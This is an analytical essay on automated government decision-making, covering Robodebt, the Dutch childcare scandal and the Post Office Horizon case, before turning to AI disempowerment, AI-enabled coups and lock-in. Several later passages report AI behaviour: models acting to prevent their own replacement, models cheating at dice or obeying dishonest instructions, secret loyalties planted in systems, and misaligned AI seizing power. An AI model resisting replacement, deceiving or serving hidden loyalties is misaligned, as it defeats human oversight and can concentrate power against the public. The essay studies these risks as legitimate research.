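Computers were deciding benefit claims, tax returns and traffic fines long before researchers tested AI agents in simulated villages. Most of these systems follow fixed rules, so they will carry out an improper instruction, or a proper one that produces an absurd result. Their history shows what changes for claimants when clerks no longer read each file.

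### From the clerk to the designer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two Dutch agencies. It starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal directly with citizens and have real discretion over what each one gets. Officials in the Dutch student grants office once knew many of their applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary, and might give a young woman a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

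The office began to use computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s its officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and from then on staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. An official looked at a case only if the student objected. Students later began to enter their own data, so typists were no longer needed. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, in which software handles whole cases and the most important employees design the systems and link them together.

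Such an office still exercises discretion, because someone must decide what the law means. Suppose the twelve-month rule that excluded the bricklayer did not say whether an incomplete month counts. Clerks might disagree about whether to count his last three weeks. A programmer has to make one choice for all claimants, and may never think of a case like his. The designers of the student finance system made such a choice about travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it.

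Appeal becomes more important when decisions are automated, since it may be the only way to reach a person. Until 1990, a Dutch driver caught speeding could explain himself to a police officer, a prosecutor and finally a judge. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate and a computer issued a fixed fine. A driver could still appeal to the prosecutor, but the prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine on the grounds that a traffic sign had been missing. At first the collection agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

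Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found further obstacles to correcting decisions. The Dutch child benefit and income tax systems had grown over many years, until even the technical staff could hardly separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. Sometimes staff could not delete a wrong decision and could only attach a note to it. Other agencies might already have used the decision, because offices use one another's output as input. Judges also had less discretion, because automation requires very detailed regulations.

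*Rule by Automation*, an article by Sparks and Jayaram summarised in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), makes a good counterargument that automation frees people from the arbitrary will of officials and deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law. The students whose grants depended on their sewing would probably have agreed. But they could hope for a kinder official, whereas only a redesign can soften a rule once it is in an automated system, as *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out.

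Bringing officials back into automated decisions may not help much. Bovens and Zouridis cite a Dutch study from 2000 in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system's support was incomplete, because officials relied on it too heavily.

### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on a person's fortnightly earnings. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings people reported with tax records. Its officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious differences a year, asking employers for details if necessary. In 2015 the government approved a cheaper method, which became known as Robodebt. The royal commission into Robodebt, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later explained the method in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

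The department asked people to explain a difference online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. A labourer might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose his job, and truthfully report no income for the other half. His employer would report A$26,000 for the year. The software would spread this over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so he would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefit. The department would demand money back and could add a 10% penalty.

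The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate. It also left people to disprove a debt that the department had not established. Some demands concerned earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to answer online.

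From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously investigated in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Many never saw the first letter because it went to an old address.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. In December 2016 the main association of welfare charities complained to the minister, and newspapers ran many stories about people who owed nothing. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point.

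Ministers instead attacked the critics. The social services department obtained a new internal opinion that supported averaging but cited no law or case. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, senior officials dismissed the 2014 advice by saying, untruthfully, that the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report accepted that the system followed the law, and for two years officials quoted it to anyone who objected.

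People could also appeal to a tribunal, and some won. The human services department corrected those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. In Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a later minister refers to at least 424 tribunal cases about the method. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance* argues that effective appeals force a system to bear some of the consequences of its errors. In these appeals, the department lost a few hundred debts but kept using the rule that had produced them.

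In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had the advice finalized. Two women then took their cases to the Federal Court. The human services department reduced one woman's debt to zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule. But her case also led officials to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, who told them in September 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In November, almost five years after the department's own lawyers first raised the problem, the minister announced the end of the practice, and the court made a declaration to the same effect in the other case.

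The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Compensation took longer. A class action settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, but it did not account for what the royal commission later uncovered, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. The broadcaster SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, who would each receive an average of A$3,800. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments will not start until mid-2028.

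Individual officials have faced few consequences. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom Holmes had referred. It found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and another by misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including the department's former head, its chief counsel and Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the scheme's development. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not use their admissions to the commission.

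### Dutch parents and British postmasters

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and later checked whether they had paid their own share of the bill. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove a payment of €200 might have to return the whole €10,000. Software played a smaller part in this than in Robodebt. A risk model selected applications for officials to inspect, and it treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection regulator later found discriminatory.

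Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, fought the authority for years. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice. The authority withheld documents, and some parents who asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for answers, as did reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL.

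The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years but abandoned it in October 2019. A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers and officials, the parliament that passed such a strict law, and the judges who enforced it. The government resigned a month later. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses.

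In the British case, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system later run by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. The self-employed postmasters who ran most branches had to make up any shortfall, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. According to the first volume of the official inquiry's report, which the retired judge Wyn Williams published in 2025, courts convicted about 1,000 people, and at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the affair.

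Alan Bates, a postmaster who lost his branch in 2003, organised the victims. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them in 2009. The Post Office insisted that its Horizon software was robust and falsely denied that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in several trials had failed to disclose known faults, but it did not tell the people he had helped to convict. When 555 postmasters sued and the first judgement went against the Post Office, it tried to have the judge removed. In December 2019, twenty years after Horizon was introduced, the judge ruled that the software had been unreliable. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions with a single law in 2024, and by mid-2025 victims had received more than £1 billion.

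### Faults in the software and decisions by people

These three affairs, often grouped together as failures of algorithms, went wrong in different ways. Horizon miscalculated. Robodebt also had bugs, and sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name, but its main fault was a calculation that worked as its designers intended. In the Dutch case, the calculation that ruined people was simple enough to do on paper.

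Managers and lawyers then prolonged each fault. If the Australian government had stopped averaging incomes in January 2017, when the errors were public knowledge, it would have spared people nearly three more years of debt demands. Postmasters went to prison only after investigators and prosecutors treated apparent shortfalls in their branch accounts as theft.

But the technology also contributed to the harm. Only automation let the Australian department pursue so many people without an officer checking whether each debt existed. The debt notices contained no explanation, so people could not tell what they had to disprove. Horizon's figures looked objective, and postmasters could not inspect the system that had produced them.

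Holmes was struck by how far officials would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings, which fits the claim that a bureaucracy works for whoever controls it from the top. Once the scheme was running, the concealment also protected the people who had designed and defended it. That seems closer to the claim that institutions have interests of their own, though the ministers had just as much to lose from the truth. Neither obliging ministers nor protecting oneself depends on the scheme being efficient. Robodebt missed its savings target, and its online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff.

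The people affected did eventually stop all three practices, but they needed courts to do it, and in the Dutch and British cases journalists and legislators as well. They also needed money and organisation, which most people with a disputed debt lack. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider the public-interest work of legal aid offices and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding. Its 57 recommendations included a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body to audit such systems. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed very similar measures in 2002.

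### Automation that works

Inquiries investigate disasters, so these cases cannot show how often automated administration goes wrong. The sample also leaves out any systems that are still making errors nobody has noticed.

Dutch child benefit is a more ordinary case. When parents register a birth, the municipality passes the details to the benefits agency, which prepares the application for them to check. In 2014, according to Zouridis and colleagues, the computer decided 77% of cases without an official. The computer also changes the payment when a child reaches 6 or 12, and raises it when another child is born. Parents who read Dutch badly or have never heard of the benefit gain most from this automation. The Dutch tax authority also lets a computer decide about 90% of some 11 million tax returns a year, using figures that come mostly from employers and other institutions. Zouridis and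 colleagues judge that automation has made such large agencies faster and fairer in many respects, because individual officials' prejudices no longer affect the result. But they give no error rates to support this, and the same tax authority was responsible for the childcare affair.

The difference between child benefit and Robodebt lies partly in the data. A birth register records a child's age, which is the fact the law uses to decide child benefit. Australian tax records did not contain fortnightly income, so the software used invented figures. The results of doing nothing also differed, since a Dutch parent who does nothing when a second child is born receives more money, while an Australian who did nothing received a debt. Dutch officials still handle cases with foreign elements, such as a birth abroad, where the data are often missing or the law is too complicated to program.

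### AI agents in public offices

AI agents can take on work that older software could not, such as reading a letter or choosing which records to consult. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public bodies are ready to supervise such agents. They interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. Separate units for data protection, security and accessibility could veto a project, but they usually became involved only at certain points, such as when a project began or added new kinds of data. Nobody regarded supervision after approval as a continuous duty. Some project teams scaled back their plans before showing them to these units. Only one official knew of a body in their own organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

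This arrangement suits a program that does the same thing every day. But an agent makes new choices between approvals, and may work across several departments' records. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the staff who use an agent to supervise it, with some central control. However, the officials they interviewed described overworked colleagues with few digital skills who saw such duties as a burden. The researchers interviewed only six people, all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, so the sample cannot represent even German administration. But the interviewees' accounts fit the older finding that officials rely too heavily on a system that handles most of a task.

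Some governments are nonetheless automating quickly. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of its federal operations. A target like this doesn't specify which decisions to automate, so that half could consist of filing and scheduling, or it could include refusing visas and benefits. Albania has formally given an AI assistant called Diella the task of managing public procurement, although TRT World describes it as a supervised tool and not a real transfer of authority. The same article points out that if someone appeals against a system that keeps changing, a court would have to establish whether it was judging last month's version or the current one.

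In the United States, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", meaning they seriously affect people's rights or safety. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, takes these figures from the White House budget office and notes that agencies are adopting AI while they cut expert staff. The totals do not measure how many of these systems decide cases or how often an official overrules them.

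Caputo proposes that each agency keep a file on every AI system it uses in a decision, recording its purpose, tests and versions. A significant change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies, and so require a new public procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. He also expects AI to help with oversight by letting courts, legislators and the public search huge administrative records cheaply. Such searches could have helped in Australia, where hundreds of unpublished tribunal decisions pointed to the same error. They would have helped the Ombudsman less, because officials gave him a false account and withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice.

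Automated administration can also leave nobody responsible for a decision, because the official followed the system and the system cannot be punished. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) calls this an "ethics sink" and argues that it results from design choices, not from the nature of AI. An institution can avoid it by naming the people who answer for each decision and making sure that staff can check the system's work. The Australian investigations partly support this argument. They traced particular deceptions to particular people, but the last findings came eleven years after the first deception.

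### Who may set the limits

Schmitz and Bryson also warn about dependence on a supplier. A company may go bankrupt, lose interest in a product or neglect its security, and a government that cannot work without the product is open to blackmail. They do not measure how common these problems are. An institution can also struggle to replace a system when it has strong reasons to do so. The Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon in 2025, more than five years after the High Court had found it unreliable, because the project to replace it was badly delayed.

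Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the defence department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the defence department's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company asked for a rehearing in October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

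The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry that the maker of a weapon or an intelligence tool might alter or restrict it, and voters did not choose the company's managers. The company's defenders can reply that if a state can punish a supplier for asking for limits, it may soon be left with suppliers who won't ask for any. A clerk who objects to an order can refuse to carry it out, but some of the models in the die-rolling experiment stopped cheating only when their instructions prohibited it.

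Neither side of the dispute gives the people under surveillance any control. A limit in a supplier's contract lasts only until the government buys from someone else, and a department's own policy lasts until its leaders change it. Congress could put the same limits into a law that would bind the department whichever model it used and that courts could enforce.

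## The argument that AI could free institutions from the people they depend on

Even a government that wants to ignore its citizens needs many of them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Some researchers argue that this need has helped protect people, alongside laws and elections, and that AI could remove the need. No state can yet do without its population, so their conclusions about AI are projections. But they also make claims about how governments have behaved in the past, some of which can be tested against historical and experimental evidence.

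### How people might lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by claiming that economies and governments at least roughly serve people's interests. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in a summary also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, mentions wars and pollution as exceptions but points out that populations, incomes and lifespans have all grown greatly.

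According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep institutions in line partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people's work and judgement, so they have a reason to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence can protect people even from rulers who care nothing about them.

AI would first weaken institutions' dependence on people. A bank with AI traders earns more than its rivals, and a politician with AI advisers wins more elections. These early users gain power, so their competitors copy them. Institutions could eventually stop needing people without anyone wanting that outcome or any AI system deceiving anyone. Later, a company's board may find that its share price falls whenever it overrules its AI. Officials may no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

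Deliberate control would then also weaken. Suppose machines lay all the bricks. The bricklayer earns no wage, so firms have little reason to make what he wants. He pays no income tax, and a strike would achieve nothing. He can still vote, but the candidates use AI to write their laws and to persuade him. A government that breaks its promises to him no longer risks losing his work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues expect failures in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of a country's income can influence its laws and what people read and watch. A government that depends on their taxes will hesitate to restrain them. If AI produces most of a country's culture, it may change what voters ask for. People might therefore lose their influence permanently and, in the extreme case, die out. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem could be very important but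 is very uncertain how likely any version of it is.

Weber thought the public would become unable to do without officials. In this argument, AI could instead end the state's dependence on the public.

### Oil states and tax states

The argument's central premise is that institutions treat people better when they need them. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money from oil instead of taxing millions of people. Kulveit and colleagues make this comparison but do not test it.

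The political scientist Michael Ross did test it, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Across 113 states between 1971 and 1997, those that exported more oil were more authoritarian, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He found some support for the explanation that oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy off discontent. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil states might differ from others for reasons that predate the oil. They followed individual countries for up to two centuries and found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over much of the industry's profit from foreign companies. If they are right,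 oil's effect depends on whether the money reaches the government, as the premise would predict.

Comparisons within one country avoid many of these difficulties. Lucie Gadenne's *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (2017) found that Brazilian municipalities provided more and better school facilities when they raised more local tax, but not when they received extra grants from the central government. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studied a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where the provincial government collected property tax in some neighbourhoods, chosen at random from 356. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. Because the choice was random, this is good evidence that taxation leads people to demand more from their government, though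 it does not show that they got more.

These studies give the premise moderate support, but the effect depends on what else a country has. *When Capital Buys Intelligence*, a forum post, contrasts Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches the population, with Norway, which spends it on public services. Two countries are weak evidence, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, which suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of income if they were established before it arrived.

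Being needed is not enough to protect people, as Weber's example of slaves shows. But democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, largely because pensioners vote. The dispute is therefore about how well votes and courts would protect people whom the state no longer needed. The closure of USAID is a discouraging example, because the agency mostly served people who could offer the American government neither votes nor labour.

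AI may free rulers from depending on their people more than oil does, because an oil state still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks. But AI could also make a country so rich that its rulers could provide for everyone at almost no cost to themselves. The historical evidence can't settle which difference would matter more.

### Whether everyone would lose

Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, doubts that all of humanity would lose influence in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that the owners of the machines would receive the income.

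Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. AI then triples output to 300 and replaces every worker. The owners now receive all 300, so people's total income has tripled, but anyone who lived on wages has no income unless the owners or the state share the proceeds. Davidson adds that even if AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people.

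He applies the same reasoning to politics. If AI systems do what their owners want and tell them the truth, he can't see why presidents and the heads of AI companies would let competition ruin them. There are only a few dozen such people, and they could use AI to help reach agreements. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses influence despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He has no data behind the figure, but his reasoning shows that Kulveit and colleagues need a further argument to get from most people losing influence to everyone losing it.

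Davidson also describes a version of the argument that he finds harder to dismiss. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies compete across several blocs of countries. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they come to think it is fine for an AI to spend resources on its own aims. People who refuse to use such systems gradually fall behind. The scenario requires AI that stays slightly misaligned, meaning its goals differ somewhat from what people intended, but doesn't try to seize power. Davidson doubts the misalignment would last, because people would set millions of capable AI systems to work on correcting it.

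He also questions the urgency, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with better tools than they have now. Arthur's model is a reason for caution, because each adoption makes it harder to change course. Waiting is safe only if people still have enough influence when they recognise the problem.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. In a real society, job losses might bring protests, new parties and laws that slow the spread of AI. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds. People respond to what they expect, not only to what has happened, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Serious conflict might therefore begin well before AI could replace most workers. Jedlička calls a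 break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity".

This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people do nothing as they lose everything. But Jedlička shows only that opposition could change the outcome, not that it would succeed. Workers in earlier conflicts could usually strike, and a strike is a threat only while the employer needs the work. If opposition comes early, as Jedlička expects, people will still have that power.

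### Seizing power with few helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a faster and more deliberate danger in *AI-enabled coups*. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many people to cooperate, some of whom might refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would need far fewer accomplices.

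A president might order military machines that openly obey one person. The head of an AI company might build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys, and those systems might pass that loyalty on to the successors they help build. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, break into computers and design weapons.

The more people a plan depends on, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose a plan to cancel an election requires 100 officials to keep quiet, and each has a 3% chance of warning somebody, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep quiet is less than 5%. If five engineers replaced the officials, it would be about 86%. A hundred copies of one AI model would not restore the protection, because they would probably all act the same way. If they all refused, though, the plan might fail completely.

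Weber's claim that the apparatus serves whoever is at the top would then be much closer to literally true. His officials obey from habit and because they need their salaries, but they can still stall, leak or resign. In the die-rolling experiment, AI systems carried out dishonest instructions far more often than people did. Shariff (2026) also draws on Weber in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, arguing that AI agents shift power to whoever sets their goals and permissions. Shariff has not tested this, but it follows fairly directly if the agents obey.

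The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the assumption, behind many such predictions, that leaders set priorities and the main problem in government is that the lower levels fail to carry them out. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) treats bureaucracies, markets and democracies as ways of processing information. Each one reduces a complicated world to a simpler version that people can act on, and always leaves something out.

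The employment office, for instance, reduces the bricklayer's working life to a number of months, which leaves out his employer's bankruptcy. A clerk who meets several such men may tell her superiors that the rule is excluding the wrong people, and they may change it. An AI that applied the rule perfectly but had no instruction to report such cases would leave the minister less informed than before. Farrell suspects in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, that the disagreement resembles an older one between Soviet planners, who hoped to direct everything by computer, and the British management theorist Stafford Beer.

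This is a strong objection to the idea that a ruler could replace officials with AI and keep the same state, but with more obedience. It is weaker against the argument about coups, because rulers can govern badly and stay in power for decades. A ruler could also have AI systems collect complaints and look for rules that don't work as intended, although a ruler who had just cancelled an election might not want that information.

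### Engineers and reluctant officials

An automated autocracy would still depend on the people who build, repair and retrain its systems. Like Weber's ruler, who was a dilettante among his officials, the autocrat could seldom judge these engineers' work, so they might delay a warning or alter a surveillance system's reports unnoticed.

Russia has shown how much a regime may need such people. When computer specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government tried to keep them all because it didn't know which of them it would need. It gave technology workers deferments from military service, exempted their firms from some taxes and subsidised their mortgages.

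Most governments also have to rent the best AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the United Arab Emirates' largest AI data centre, under American law. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Renting AI may make a monarch less afraid of his own generals, but it also lets a foreign government shut down part of his state.

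None of this gives the public control. Engineers are few and well paid, and the ruler can watch them more closely than an army. The engineers might use their position to bargain for themselves or to support a rival, as palace guards have often done. If AI eventually maintains itself, even the ruler's dependence on engineers could end, but that too is a projection.

Officials in China have resisted an AI system that monitored them for signs of corruption. The system, Zero Trust, compared records from more than 150 government databases. Only 30 counties and cities used it, but it had helped to catch 8,721 officials by early 2019. Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* reported at that time that officials were resisting it. Local governments began to withdraw it under pressure from the people it monitored.

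Some of them may have had honest reasons. Futurism's *Did it work too well?* quotes a researcher on the project who said that the system was usually right but poor at explaining how it had reached a conclusion, so a person had to work closely with it. People also made every final decision. Because Zero Trust helped investigators rather than replacing them, we can learn little from its withdrawal about a system that could act on its own findings.

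The national leadership has since pressed for more such tools. In January 2025 President Xi Jinping called for a better-equipped campaign against corruption, and the party's discipline commission stressed the use of large databases. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes how investigators detained an administrator of state assets in Zhejiang province after AI flagged suspicious bids for public projects. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes. Local officials could get rid of one system, but they could not keep AI out of anti-corruption work once Beijing's leaders wanted it. Most citizens would presumably welcome the arrest of a corrupt administrator, but the same methods could identify an official who had quietly helped a dissident.

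### Regimes that might not end

A ruler who no longer needed other people would still die, and successors might want something different. The long-term argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do, could remove this limit too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for that long. They do not claim that anyone will do this.

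Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how AI might free an institution from the people it depends on. A dominant country, company or alliance could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, make every military and police machine obey that constitution, and prevent anyone from building machines that do not. It could store copies of the AGI in many places and, as the working copies learn, regularly load the original to check that their goals have not changed. MacAskill compares consulting the original to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American Constitution means, instead of relying on judges to interpret it.

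Copying makes accidental change very unlikely. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and machines compare the copies annually and restore the version most of them share. With three copies, the original is lost only if at least two fail in the same year, a chance of about 3 in 10,000. With nine, at least five must fail, and the chance falls to about 1 in 80 million. But this assumes the copies fail independently. A mistake in the original would be in all of them, and the checks would preserve it.

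The regime would also have to avoid the events that ended earlier ones. MacAskill suggests that its leaders might live indefinitely, or design a next generation that shares their values. Very capable AI could foresee rebellions, epidemics and the leaders' own errors. Once people had discovered nearly everything, new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power. If the regime ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could replace it. The theory of structural inertia predicts that rigid organisations eventually fail when the public comes to want something different, but they fail partly because something else takes their place.

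MacAskill thinks people in such a world might well support the regime, because somebody had designed them to. That would be an extreme form of the shell that Baehr distinguishes from the cage.

A regime might not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure itself for only 10 years, but uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 95% chance of surviving each period, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to about 10,000 years. If it instead had a 95% chance of surviving each decade, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long. The argument therefore depends on the yearly risk continuing to fall.

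Observed institutions give this assumption limited support. After their first few years, American agencies mostly became less likely to end as they aged, but listed companies did not. None of these institutions had AGI, so they may be a poor guide to ones that do. MacAskill answers this kind of scepticism by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly until it settles. But nobody can tell from past instability whether history will also settle.

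Several things could still end such a regime. Its rulers might change their minds or quarrel, and MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator might later give up power. A group that controls only one country would remain vulnerable to other countries. The AGI might have the wrong goals from the start, or a vague constitution might not clearly cover a situation its founders never imagined. MacAskill says the necessary events are likely enough to deserve attention, though he isn't confident they will happen.

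### Who would be in control

All these arguments describe people losing control, but they differ on who or what gains it. In the original argument about gradual disempowerment, competition drives what institutions do, and nobody need be in charge. In a coup, a person or group takes control. An AI system might also have aims of its own and keep the power that people gave it.

| What keeps control | How it might happen | What people have observed so far |
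|---|---|---|
| An institution that nobody fully directs | Rival firms and states hand more and more decisions to AI, and none can afford to stop alone | Automated offices that repeated errors for years, but no state that can do without its people |
| A ruler | One person replaces officers and officials with systems that obey only that person | AI that helps to monitor officials, but no known coup in which AI took the place of soldiers |
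| An AI system with aims of its own | The system keeps or extends power that people gave it for another purpose | Tests in which some models acted to prevent their own replacement |

One of these situations could lead to another. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter who relies on AI to seize a country must trust it with enormous power when few people are available to control it. A misaligned system could then take the country for itself. Likewise, firms and ministries that automate because their rivals do might build systems that a later ruler takes over, much as Weber expected rulers to take over ordinary bureaucracies.

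The distinction matters when an institution goes wrong, because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Officials who fear a disobedient AI may want systems that always follow the orders of the person in charge, but if they fear that person, they may want systems that sometimes refuse.

### What safeguards could achieve

According to 80,000 Hours, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people and AI each have, requiring human oversight, taxing the income from AI, and strengthening democracy. They regard some of these measures as stopgaps.

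Measurement is probably the easiest place to start. A government could publish what share of its revenue comes from taxing people's earnings, or how often its officials overrule an AI system. Publishing these figures wouldn't stop a trend by itself, but it might reveal one while people could still respond. Human oversight is harder to keep meaningful because officials come to rely heavily on automated systems. A firm or country that supervises its AI closely may also fall behind one that doesn't, so a rule requiring oversight would have to bind competitors too.

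Taxing AI companies would give governments the money to support people without wages. But it would also make them more like oil states, with most of their revenue coming from a few firms. Spreading ownership of the companies among citizens might help, because the state would then tax millions of people's dividends. Even so, it could collect that tax directly from the companies, and citizens would have no labour to withhold. Norway's experience with oil suggests that people should secure strong courts and elections before the new revenue arrives.

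Another proposal is to give everyone an AI system that represents their interests. Davidson thinks this could solve many problems of oversight. Such a system might have helped the Australians who received false debt notices see what was wrong with the notices. The proposal's value would depend on who built and controlled the systems. If one company supplied both the government's AI and the citizen's, a secret loyalty could affect both.

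To prevent coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI that refuses to help anyone seize power illegitimately, check it for secret loyalties, and give several parties access to the most capable systems. The first requires the AI to recognise an illegitimate order. That is easy when soldiers storm a parliament, but much harder in a case like the attempted mass dismissals at the American consumer bureau, which even judges disagreed about. An AI that refused such orders on its own judgement would have a veto over an elected government, while one that always obeyed would offer no protection. The AI could perhaps suspend the most drastic orders until a court or legislature confirmed them, but that would protect people only while the court and the legislature were independent of whoever gave the order.

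Sharing access also has a drawback, since more people could then misuse dangerous systems. But it addresses a weakness that the other measures don't. Tests for secret loyalties, for example, are of little use if the group running them planted the loyalty.

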